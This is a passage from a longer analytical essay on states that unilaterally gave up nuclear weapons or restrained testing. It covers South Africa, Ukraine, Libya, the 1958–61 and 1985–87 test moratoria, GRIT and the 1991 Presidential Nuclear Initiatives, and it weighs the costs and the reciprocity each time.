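South Africa, Ukraine and Libya all gave up nuclear weapons or the attempt to build them, and two of the three were later attacked. In 1990 and 1991 South Africa dismantled six bombs it had built itself. Ukraine gave up weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances and payment, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya abandoned an unfinished programme in 2003 in return for normal relations with the West, and in 2011 Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

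People who think renunciation is dangerous cite Ukraine and Libya far more often than landmines or germ weapons, because the losses that followed were enormous and easy to see. Responsible Statecraft (2023) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who asked whether Vladimir Putin would have dared to invade if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons. South Africa gets less attention because nobody attacked it. The three countries gave up very different things. South Africa had finished bombs under its own control, Ukraine had thousands of weapons that it could not launch, and Libya had mostly crates of equipment.

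### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa began studying nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining and construction, and changed the aim to deterrence in about 1977. Its apartheid policies had left it isolated and short of imported arms. Portugal had withdrawn from nearby Angola and Mozambique, and Cuban troops, who eventually numbered 50,000, had arrived in Angola. This account comes from Stumpf (1995), who ran the state Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs.

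The bombs used the simplest design, in which a gun fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. NTI, an American non-profit group, estimates that each contained 50 to 60 kilograms of uranium and would have exploded with a force of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. A modified Buccaneer bomber could have carried them. According to Stumpf, the whole programme cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

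South Africa did not plan to use its nuclear bombs in battle. Under a strategy approved in 1978, the government would at first neither confirm nor deny having them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States or another power about them. If nobody then intervened to remove the threat, it would announce the bombs or test one underground. The bombs were therefore useful mainly if they could frighten Washington into helping. Nobody knows whether they would have, because the strategy never got past its first stage.

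The danger had largely passed by the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. An agreement signed in December 1988 provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in southern Africa. De Klerk approved dismantling in principle that November. Stumpf says that the bombs had become unnecessary and could even be a liability, because South Africa wanted to join the NPT and end its isolation. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* says that de Klerk had always doubted the bombs made sense, and that his government did not want to be burdened with them during its political reforms.

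Critics have long suspected that the white government also disarmed because it did not want to leave nuclear bombs to a black majority government. That may well have played a part, but de Klerk left his successors the enriched uranium, which had been the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. Whatever its motives, South Africa is a clear example of the selection effect, because it gave up its bombs after losing its main reason for having them.

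### Disarmament in secret

South Africa secretly dismantled its nuclear bombs between July 1990 and September 1991. It joined the NPT in July 1991 without mentioning them, which the treaty allowed because it covers only what a state has after joining. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the African National Congress pressed for full disclosure. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993.

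The IAEA then had to check that South Africa had not hidden a bomb or the uranium for one. Inspectors tried to reconstruct about twenty years of production at the enrichment plant. More than 270 cylinders of the plant's waste together held more uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, than the enriched uranium did, and the operators had never measured the waste precisely. A small percentage error in measuring the waste could therefore have concealed enough material for a weapon. The inspectors took 21 months to reach a favorable conclusion, even though South Africa had invited them to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason".

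The uranium also preserved South Africa's option to rearm. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that the country still had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and another 55 kilograms at 80% enrichment, all under inspection. That would be enough for about six bombs of the old design. The factory had built less than one bomb a year because it had to wait for the enrichment plant to produce uranium, so a government that already had the uranium could probably have rebuilt the arsenal much faster.

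South Africa gained a good deal diplomatically. In 1977 it had lost its seat on the IAEA's governing board, and American restrictions had held up fuel for its reactors. By 1995 it was mediating at the NPT's main review conference. But other countries welcomed it back mostly because it had ended apartheid, and a democratic South Africa that had secretly kept its six bombs might have received much of the same welcome, at least until the bombs were discovered.

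### What Ukraine inherited

When the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, more than 4,000 of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Most were short-range tactical weapons, which went to Russia by May 1992. That left 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers with about a thousand cruise missiles, according to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017).

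Only the Russian president had the codes and equipment to launch the missiles. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, shared a spoken code with the general who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, and the general was not supposed to carry out an order from Moscow without it. Kravchuk could therefore try to prevent a launch, but only if the general was loyal to him. He had asked for a button that would physically block a launch, but Ukrainian engineers told him they could not install one without Russian help.

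Ukraine could not launch its nuclear weapons, but it did possess the warheads, so the common statement that it never controlled them is only partly true. Mariana Budjeryn, a Ukrainian-born researcher at Harvard, wrote in her 2022 book *Inheriting the Bomb* that Russia kept control of the central storage sites. She withdrew this claim in *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), in which Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues discuss her book. Steven Pifer, who had negotiated with Ukraine as an American diplomat, had heard from both Ukrainian officials and retired Russian officers that Ukrainians alone guarded the warheads.

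Estimates from 1993 suggest that Ukraine could have gained independent launch control in 6 to 18 months. It had built one of the two types of missile, the SS-24, and its factories made guidance systems and launch-control hardware. But the Soviet Union had designed these missiles to hit the United States. The SS-24 could not hit anything closer than about 2,700 kilometres, so it would have overshot all of European Russia. The older SS-19 had a short enough minimum range to hit Moscow, but its fuel was highly toxic and its service life was due to end in 1998. The bombers may have been the easiest to take over. The American analyst Bruce Blair called the code locks on their cruise missiles "gimmicks designed to buy time".

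Ukraine would have found keeping an arsenal for decades much harder than seizing it. It had uranium mines but no plants to enrich uranium or make warheads. In mid-1993 its space agency estimated that building these plants and a new guidance system would cost $3 billion. The foreign ministry thought that once the inherited warheads wore out, in five to ten years, reprocessing their material would cost another $400–500 million a year. The Kyiv Independent reports a 1990s estimate that Ukraine would have needed five to seven years to restore its nuclear capability.

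### Mearsheimer's case and Budjeryn's reply

Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that the United States should help Ukraine keep its nuclear weapons. In his view, they were the only reliable deterrent, because a Ukrainian army would eventually lose to Russia, which was about three times as powerful by the usual measures, and no Western country would risk war with Russia to protect Ukraine. Relations with Russia were still tolerable in 1993, but the two countries shared a long border and were already quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet.

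Mearsheimer also tried to show that such an arsenal would survive an attack. In his scenario, a surprise Russian strike destroys every bomber and 90% of the missiles, leaving 18 missiles with 128 warheads. If only a tenth of these reached Russian cities, 13 would explode there, which he thought should be enough to deter anyone. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on Ukraine being able to launch the missiles and aim them at European Russia, neither of which it could do in 1993.

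Mearsheimer's article was popular in Ukraine's parliament. According to Sinovets and Budjeryn, a non-governmental organisation gave members translations of it and of Miller's rebuttal, *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993). The next day the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's article and none of Miller's. Yet very few Ukrainian politicians proposed an independent deterrent against Russia. The best-known advocate of keeping the missiles, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to operate them jointly with Russia, partly as protection against the United States.

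Budjeryn attributes this to several obstacles besides cost. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear, and parliament had declared in 1990 that it wanted Ukraine to become a non-nuclear state. Ukraine depended on Russia for the fuel in its nuclear power stations, which supplied about 30% of its energy. It also needed Western loans during a severe economic collapse, and keeping the weapons would probably have led to sanctions and isolation instead. In Giacomo's interview with her, *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), she said that giving up the weapons had been the right decision.

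She also said in the interview that the missiles' long range would have prevented Ukraine from using them to deter Russia. This seems too strong, given what her earlier paper says about the SS-19 and the bombers. That paper concludes that Ukraine started with better technology than India, Pakistan or North Korea, all of which eventually built nuclear weapons. The technical obstacles would have made a Ukrainian arsenal slow and expensive to build, but probably not impossible.

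The more important disagreement is about what would have happened while Ukraine was building its deterrent. Mearsheimer thought Russia would not dare attack, because it could never be sure of destroying every warhead. Similar doubts had probably helped protect China in 1969. But China could launch its weapons, whereas Ukraine would have spent 6 to 18 months openly trying to take control of missiles that Russia considered its own. Mearsheimer's answer to the threat of isolation was that the United States could stop opposing a nuclear Ukraine. That is a reasonable criticism of American policy, but the Ukrainian government had to base its decision on the policy Washington actually had.

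### The payment and the Budapest Memorandum

Ukraine bargained hard before it gave up the remaining weapons. In April 1993, according to UNITED24 Media's *A timeline of how Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal for peace*, 162 politicians signed a statement listing 13 preconditions. That November, parliament agreed to eliminate only 42% of the warheads unless it received security guarantees and payment. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled most of the terms. Russia would supply reactor fuel to compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. The last strategic warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

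The security promises came in the Budapest Memorandum, which Russia, Britain, the United States and Ukraine signed on 5 December 1994. The *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) contains six short points. The three nuclear powers promised to:

- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the United Nations Charter allows;
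- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons;
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.

All four countries also promised to consult if a question arose about these commitments.

None of the three powers promised to fight for Ukraine, and the memorandum sets no penalty for breaking it. Even the promise to go to the Security Council covers only nuclear attacks, and Russia can veto anything the council proposes. The English text uses the word "assurances", while the Russian and Ukrainian texts, which are equally valid, use words that mean "guarantees". The commitments are the same in every language, but the difference in wording has encouraged a belief that Ukraine received more than it did. Budjeryn says the Ukrainian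 negotiators knew they were getting less than they had wanted. Most of the promises repeated ones that the three powers had already made in the UN Charter and elsewhere.

### What the invasions of 2014 and 2022 show

Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014. Britain and the United States met Ukraine in Paris that March for the promised consultation, but the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not attend, although he was in the city. In an interview with Connecticut Public (2022), Budjeryn said that Russia claims it made its promises to a different Ukrainian government. She rejected this argument because such agreements bind countries, not governments.

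The invasions show that Russia's promise was worth very little, and that Mearsheimer was right about the danger and about the West's reluctance to fight. He was wrong that Ukraine would inevitably keep its weapons. He also underestimated its army, which stopped Russia from taking Kyiv in 2022.

But the invasions do not show what would have happened if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons. Pifer points out that it would have lost its partnership with the United States and much of the aid it received in the 1990s, so it would have been a different country by 2014. Its inherited warheads would have worn out long before then, and it could have deterred Russia only by building new ones, probably under sanctions.

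A nuclear arsenal would probably have helped Ukraine less in 2014 than in 2022. Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea with almost no fighting. To stop them, Ukraine would have had to threaten Russian cities, and that threat would have been hard to believe. Nuclear weapons did not stop India from bombing Pakistani air bases in 2025 or Ukraine from occupying part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024. But the advance on Kyiv in February 2022 threatened the Ukrainian state itself. A government in that position might well use nuclear weapons, and Russian leaders would have had to take that possibility seriously.

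The effect of Russia's nuclear arsenal on the war is some evidence that Ukraine lost something valuable by disarming. NATO countries refused to send troops, largely because they feared a nuclear war. Budjeryn told Euromaidan Press that the same fear delayed weapons deliveries and that many Ukrainians died as a result.

Whether a Ukrainian nuclear arsenal would have been worth the money depends heavily on how Russia would have reacted in the 1990s. As a rough calculation, building the plants would have cost $3 billion, and twenty years of upkeep at $500 million a year another $10 billion. If a full-scale war does $500 billion of damage, the $13 billion arsenal would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of war by 2.6 percentage points, which seems quite achievable for a working deterrent. But if trying to build the arsenal had raised the chance of an equally destructive Russian attack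 in the 1990s by 5 points, and having it had lowered the later chance by the same amount, Ukraine would have spent the money without gaining any security. Sanctions would have added to the bill. Someone who agrees with Mearsheimer that Russia would have held back should conclude that Ukraine made a costly mistake by giving up its weapons.

Budjeryn found, however, that fear of a major Russian war was not widespread in Kyiv in the early 1990s, and Pifer thinks the outcome could have been quite different if it had been. Ukraine's leaders also neglected the army, their substitute for a nuclear deterrent. In March 2014 the acting defence minister admitted that only about 6,000 soldiers were ready for combat. Giving up nuclear weapons did not require Ukraine to let its army weaken, and a stronger one might have made the seizure of Crimea much riskier for Russia.

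### Libya's unfinished programme

Libya had much less to give up. It had bought designs and equipment from the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan and had ordered about 10,000 advanced centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. By 2003 it had set up only a few centrifuges of an older type and had enriched no uranium. It had drawings of a bomb but apparently nobody qualified to judge them. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Gaddafi announced that he would give up the programme, along with his chemical weapons.

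The United States rewarded Gaddafi fairly quickly, lifting most of its economic sanctions in 2004 and restoring full diplomatic relations in 2006. Western oil companies also returned. The United States then presented the bargain to North Korea as a "Libya model" for improving relations with the West, according to PRI (2011). But no Western government had promised to protect Gaddafi from a rebellion.

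A rebellion began in February 2011. In March, as Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. France, Britain, the United States and other countries then bombed his forces for seven months, and rebels killed him in October.

*Nuclear lesson from Libya*, an opinion article in the Christian Science Monitor, argued that Gaddafi should have kept his programme, and imagined him able to destroy an American base in Italy. A few working bombs probably would have changed the intervention. An expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said planners would have to assume that a threatened leader might use them, and that even a bluff would change "the entire strategy". But Gaddafi had no bombs in 2003 and would have had only about seven years to make one before the intervention. South Africa, with better scientists and its own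 uranium industry, started building its pilot enrichment plant in 1971 and did not put enriched uranium into a bomb until late 1979. Libya would also have lost its main supplier, because the Khan network collapsed in early 2004. Other countries might also have attacked Libya's nuclear facilities, as Israel attacked a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007.

Libya therefore probably gave up only a small chance of having a weapon by 2011. A bomb would have been useless against rebels in Gaddafi's own cities, although it might have kept foreign aircraft away while his army defeated the rebels. That would have benefited Gaddafi greatly, but many Libyans wanted him gone, and the five-part account is supposed to measure the cost to a state, not to its ruler.

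### The five-part account for each country

| | South Africa | Ukraine | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost after substitutes | Close to zero, because the threat had faded | Possibly very large by 2022 (guess) | Probably small, because a bomb by 2011 was unlikely (guess) |
| Harm from rivals' response | None known | Probably small apart from the lost deterrent (guess) | Perhaps made intervention slightly easier (guess) |
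| Rebuilding time | One to three years, with the uranium it kept (guess) | Five to seven years, by a 1990s estimate | More than seven years to finish a first bomb (guess) |
| Money saved | About $20 million a year | $3 billion, then $400–500 million a year, by 1993 estimates | Unknown |
| Diplomatic return | NPT membership and nuclear trade, though the end of apartheid mattered more | Reactor fuel, money for dismantling and Western aid, but failed assurances | About seven years of normal relations and trade |

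In Ukraine's column, the damage from the invasions belongs under "value lost" to the extent that nuclear weapons would have prevented it. Including it under "rivals' response" as well would count it twice. The most important entry is reasonably certain only in South Africa's column.

### The lessons that governments drew

On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which the United States had used "sweet words" about security and better relations, as quoted in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. According to the Deccan Herald, the ministry described North Korea's policy of putting the military first as a "very valuable deterrent for averting a war". Hwang (2011), in *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*, reported that on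 the same day the US State Department rejected the connection between the disarmament and the bombing.

North Korea has repeated the argument since. After a later nuclear test, its state news agency wrote of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned their programmes halfway, according to Transcend Media Service's *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*. Kim Jong Un has said he learned "a lesson from the Middle Eastern countries", according to the Wilson Center's *North Korea's Lesson from Gaddafi*. In May 2018, when the American national security adviser John Bolton proposed following Libya's example, a North Korean vice foreign minister angrily rejected the comparison with Libya.

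These statements are good evidence of how North Korea justifies its weapons, but weaker evidence of why it has them. North Korea tested two bombs, in 2006 and 2009, before the attack on Libya, and a government that wants to keep its weapons has good reason to publicise such a story. 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011) predicted that any officials in Pyongyang who still favoured a disarmament deal would now keep quiet. North Korea did hold summits with the United States in 2018 and 2019, so the attack did not end negotiations altogether. It probably strengthened a decision that North Korea's leaders had already made.

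Other governments have drawn similar conclusions. In March 2011 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, mocked Gaddafi for handing his nuclear equipment to the West. In Ukraine, some members of parliament proposed leaving the NPT after Russia seized Crimea, and public support for nuclear weapons reached 49.3% in 2014, above the previous high of 33% in 1994. But Ukraine's government did not try to build them. President Petro Poroshenko called the idea irresponsible, according to *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*.

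Ukraine might now be able to make a crude bomb faster than the old estimates suggest. A specialist interviewed in Meduza's *More exasperation than anything* (2024) thought it could perhaps extract enough plutonium for one bomb from spent reactor fuel within a year. But one bomb would not give Ukraine a second-strike force, and Russia would have a strong reason to attack the plant before Ukraine finished.

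### The cost to later disarmament

If a state disarms in return for promises and another state breaks them, some of the harm falls on countries that had no part in the bargain. Budjeryn thinks that assurances like those in the Budapest Memorandum are now much less useful for persuading other states to disarm, and asks what anyone could promise North Korea. The five-part account omits this harm because it covers only the renouncing state's gains and losses. The harm could be large, since a country that refuses to disarm may threaten its neighbours for decades.

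The damage comes mainly from Russia's breach of its promise, though Britain and the United States may have made it worse. Budjeryn complains that they sent Ukraine billions of dollars in military aid without presenting it as a consequence of the memorandum. Saying so would have required almost nothing more of them, and it would have given other governments reason to believe that a state that disarms can expect help if attacked. That help would still have come after the attack, too late for a government worried mainly about surviving the first week.

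The other countries delivered the reactor fuel and the money for dismantling to Ukraine within a few years, but the promises that had to last for decades failed. A state considering disarmament now has good reason to ask for more benefits in advance, or for a hedge like South Africa's stock of uranium. If it kept such a stock, its rivals would have to accept that it could rearm fairly quickly, and inspectors would have to guard the material for as long as it existed.

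## Nuclear test moratoria and the 1991 cuts, where an answer was sought

The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes took a step alone because they hoped the other would copy it, whereas South Africa, Ukraine and Libya did not expect any other country to disarm in return. R in the five-part account becomes negative if the rival follows, but if the rival does nothing, the state gains only whatever goodwill its restraint earns from other countries.

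### Osgood's theory of small steps

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known theory of how unilateral steps can draw reciprocal ones. He saw an arms race as a loop in which each side's threats provoke equally threatening replies, and he thought one side could start to reverse it without waiting for an agreement. He called the method GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction.

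A state using GRIT announces a small step in advance and explains that it wants to reduce tension. It invites the rival to do something similar but carries out the step on schedule whether or not the rival agrees. If the rival reciprocates, the state can take a riskier step next. If the rival exploits the step, the state resists that move and then goes back to small steps. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate against an attack.

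The rival has to decide whether the step is sincere, and it learns very little from a step that is easy to take. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Moscow really wants restraint. If a sincere government would take an easy step 60% of the time, and an insincere one would take it 50% of the time for the publicity, Washington should raise its estimate only to 34% after seeing it. If the step requires such a large sacrifice that a sincere government would take it 40% of the time and an insincere one only 5%, the estimate should rise to 77%. The rival also has to be able to see the sacrifice to learn anything from it.

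This is a problem for GRIT, because Osgood wanted the early steps to be small enough to be safe, and small steps usually require little sacrifice. His answer was that the state should persist. A state that restrains itself for months without a reply sacrifices more than one that makes a single gesture.

### The testing pause of 1958–61

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower's moratorium took effect on 31 October, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also refrain, and Britain stopped too. Because each side's restraint depended on the other's, the pause was closer to an unwritten bargain than to a unilateral renunciation. But there were no inspections, and any of the three countries could resume testing at will.

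Talks on a permanent ban got stuck on inspections. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy and discover how badly it had exaggerated its number of deliverable weapons. A Project Syndicate article on the anniversary of the testing pause's collapse describes the pause as fragile from the beginning, with weapons establishments pushing hard to resume testing. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though it did not.

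On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing with a series of about 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Time's *The Atom* reported that few people in Washington doubted that the American lead had been "badly cut". Most experts thought the Soviets must have been preparing for at least a year. Time reported in 1962 that a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had studied the tests and found that the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in many areas and had overtaken it in some. Soviet designers could now get much more explosive power from a bomb of a given weight.

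The moratorium was only partly responsible for the Soviet gains, which came from Soviet tests. Without the pause, the Soviet Union would probably have made many of the same gains sooner. The United States lost three years of testing, but because it was ahead, it also benefited from the halt in Soviet tests.

Being unprepared when the pause ended clearly hurt the United States. It resumed underground testing in Nevada within two weeks but did not start a new atmospheric series until April 1962, more than seven months after the Soviets. Staying ready to test during the pause would have removed most of that delay. American military leaders learned from this, and when the Senate considered a partial test ban in 1963, they insisted on staying ready to resume atmospheric tests.

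That treaty followed a step much like those in GRIT. In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and in August the two superpowers and Britain signed a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Kennedy's announcement may have helped, but the three countries had been negotiating since 1958. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, points out that underground testing then became routine, so the treaty did more for public health than for arms control.

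### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985 to 1987

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In June he wrote privately to President Ronald Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing. On 28 July he wrote again to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. He announced this publicly the next day.

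The United States never joined the moratorium. Gorbachev extended it several times, and during the 19 months it lasted, the United States conducted more than 20 tests, according to Bidgood and Revill. Soviet military leaders objected to holding back while the United States kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after an American test that month.

Reagan's officials had several reasons for refusing. Many remembered 1961 and, in the words of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on the Soviet Union, were determined "never to be taken in again". They also thought Moscow was giving up very little. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union was finishing a round of modernisation and seemed to have carried out an unusually large number of tests just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had no more tests to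 do and that the United States could not catch up if it stopped too.

Some officials suspected that the Soviet offer's real target was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. They were at least partly right. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The offer could still have been sincere, since a government can want both to improve relations and to hold back its rival, but the risk to American weapons research gave Washington a good reason to refuse.

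The moratorium did contribute to the later ratification of two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground tests. American and Soviet experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss testing. In 1988 they visited each other's test sites and then carried out a joint experiment in measuring explosions. This work made ratification possible, and both treaties took effect in December 1990, more than five years after Gorbachev's announcement. Scholars whom Bidgood and Revill cite also credit the moratorium with softening Western suspicion of the Soviet Union.

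It is hard to tell how much of this Gorbachev's restraint caused. In September 1984, almost a year before the moratorium, Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites, and he answered Gorbachev by repeating the idea. The two governments might have agreed to the same experiment without a Soviet pause. The moratorium probably gave them more reason to talk about testing, and it made a Soviet government that had always resisted inspection look more serious about the subject. Crediting it with the treaties would probably overstate its effect.

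The Soviet Union's loss was also modest, because it needed tests less than usual at the time and could resume them within weeks. R excludes the American tests because the United States would have carried them out anyway.

### The cuts of 1991

In August 1991 Communist hardliners detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. The coup failed within days, but it left President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, particularly its thousands of tactical weapons. These were battlefield weapons, such as nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles, and many were small and widely scattered. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate.

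On 27 September Bush announced on television what became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. It would also take its strategic bombers off alert and cancel several new missiles. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same but was prepared to go ahead even if it did not.

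Gorbachev answered eight days later. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, and to take tactical weapons off surface ships and multipurpose submarines. He also took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert and stopped nuclear testing for a year. He promised to go 1,000 warheads below the limit in START, the strategic arms treaty the two countries had signed in July. In January 1992 Bush announced more cuts, and Boris Yeltsin, now president of an independent Russia, announced his own the next day.

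Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest nuclear cuts up to that time. He cites these figures from Joshua Handler of Princeton University:

| | Tactical weapons in 1991 | Tactical weapons in 2001 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,165 | 1,670 | 77% |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 15,000–21,700 | 3,590 | 76–83% |

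The United States gave up little that it wanted. A study by the Joint Chiefs' staff had found nuclear artillery expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons had made it largely obsolete. The Navy was already interested in getting nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships, and some NATO allies wanted the weapons in Europe gone. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July, so the Soviet invasion that most of these weapons were meant to stop had become very unlikely, though Defense Secretary Dick Cheney's staff argued that weapons based near the front reassured allies. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that the United States promised to keep tactical weapons off its ships only in "normal circumstances", which left it free to put them back in a crisis.

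Sceptics say both countries would have made these cuts anyway. The United States had already retired several kinds of tactical weapon before Bush spoke. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian member of parliament, said in 1999 that the Soviet weapons would have become obsolete and been dismantled in any case. The Soviet army had also begun moving tactical weapons out of some of the smaller republics before the coup. According to the National Security Archive (2016), many of the ideas Bush took up were proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.

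The sceptics are probably right about the weapons' eventual fate, but timing mattered a great deal in 1991, with the Soviet Union about to break up. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and needed persuading to answer it. Without Bush's announcement, Gorbachev would have had to persuade them to accept unilateral cuts. The expected savings, which a Soviet official estimated at about 11 billion roubles, also helped, but the economic crisis had not been enough to bring about the cuts before Bush's announcement.

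### What nobody verified

The two governments did not agree to inspections or exchange lists of weapons. They made their pledges in speeches that never defined exactly what the pledges covered. Nobody outside Moscow knows how many tactical weapons the Soviet Union had in 1991, or therefore how many Russia should have destroyed. Even the American figures are inconsistent. The United States supposedly had 850 warheads for its Lance missile, but documents released later show that it had dismantled 1,170 of them by 1997.

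The American government judged in 2020 that Russia was not keeping all its promises, because Russia still had nuclear warheads for short-range missiles in its ground forces. Two years later, according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department found that Russia was complying with the same commitments. Russia said in 2018 that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75%. That figure is close to Handler's estimate, but no outsider has checked it.

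In March 2026 an American commander put Russia's stock of warheads for non-strategic weapons, roughly the same category as tactical weapons, at up to 2,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reports that Russia has about ten times as many as the United States. On Handler's figures, the Soviet Union had two to three times as many tactical weapons as the United States in 1991, and Russia had about twice as many in 2001. The gap became tenfold only after that, so the promises of 1991 are at most a small part of the explanation, though critics of the initiatives could cite the gap as proof that the United States disarmed while Russia didn't. The United States' own nuclear and conventional forces, which didn't depend on those promises, have also limited the harm to it from unverified Russian weapons.

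### The test halt since 1992

Gorbachev's second test moratorium, announced in October 1991, worked much better than his first. Members of Congress responded with a bill to suspend American testing, which Bush signed in October 1992, and the United States has not tested since. The Soviet Union gave up less this time, because Kazakhstan had closed the main Soviet test site in August 1991. France and China stopped testing in 1996, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021).

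The halt probably favours the United States, which has tested more than any other country and can use computer simulations and laboratory experiments to learn much of what it once learned from explosions. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would let them catch up.

The moratorium's future is still uncertain. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein 2025) describes the confusion over whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flight tests. In November 2026 a Russian envoy, Mikhail Ulyanov, said that some country might resume tests and that Russia would respond if one did, according to the Moscow broadcaster Moskva 24.

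Verification also remains difficult. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an American experiment meant to help detect decoupled tests, which China is alleged to be conducting in secret. In such a test, the explosion takes place in a large underground space that muffles the shock. A country that tested this way could learn something while its rivals observed a moratorium, though probably less than the Soviet Union learned from its open tests in 1961.

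### When rivals answer

Bidgood and Revill compare the 1985 moratorium and the 1991 cuts with the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate if both countries are at similar stages of modernisation. In 1985 the Soviet Union was near the end of its modernisation programme while the United States was in the middle of its own, but by 1991 both had largely finished. They also recommend taking steps that demand sacrifice and are hard to reverse, building on recent arms control successes, and visibly keeping a promise even if the rival neither copies nor believes it.

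They also recommend discussing a step privately with the rival before announcing it. Reagan's officials dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium as a "grandstand call" partly because he made it public a day after telling them. Reagan handled his reply no better, since the White House publicised its invitation to the Nevada test site just before Gorbachev's announcement, and the Soviet news agency called this a distraction.

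The advice is sensible, but these cases don't support it very strongly. In 1985 Gorbachev raised a joint moratorium with Reagan seven weeks before declaring his own. In 1991 Bush sent a diplomat to brief Gorbachev and telephoned him the same day he went on television, so Gorbachev had less notice than Reagan had. Nixon apparently gave the Soviets no private warning in 1969, and a treaty still followed. Bush's courtesy may have mattered less than the fact that he and Gorbachev already knew and trusted each other. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge they can't separate the two effects.

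Modernisation is a more convincing explanation, but it conflicts with their advice about how much to give up. A state that has just finished building new weapons gives up little when it stops testing or building, and its rival will notice, as Reagan did. The United States also gave up little in the 1991 cuts, yet the Soviet Union reciprocated, probably because by then it could make similar cuts without giving up much either. How much the first state gives up may therefore matter less than how much its rival would have to give up in reply.

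Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases are too few for general rules. Nearly everything that might matter changed between 1985 and 1991: the leaders knew each other better, the Cold War was ending, the Soviet economy was collapsing and both countries had finished their new weapons. Any of these changes could explain why one initiative was refused and another accepted. All three cases also involve the same two superpowers, which had large arsenals and could absorb mistakes. Tests of the theory elsewhere would be more informative, and two recent attempts offer some evidence.

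### Anti-satellite tests and intermediate-range missiles
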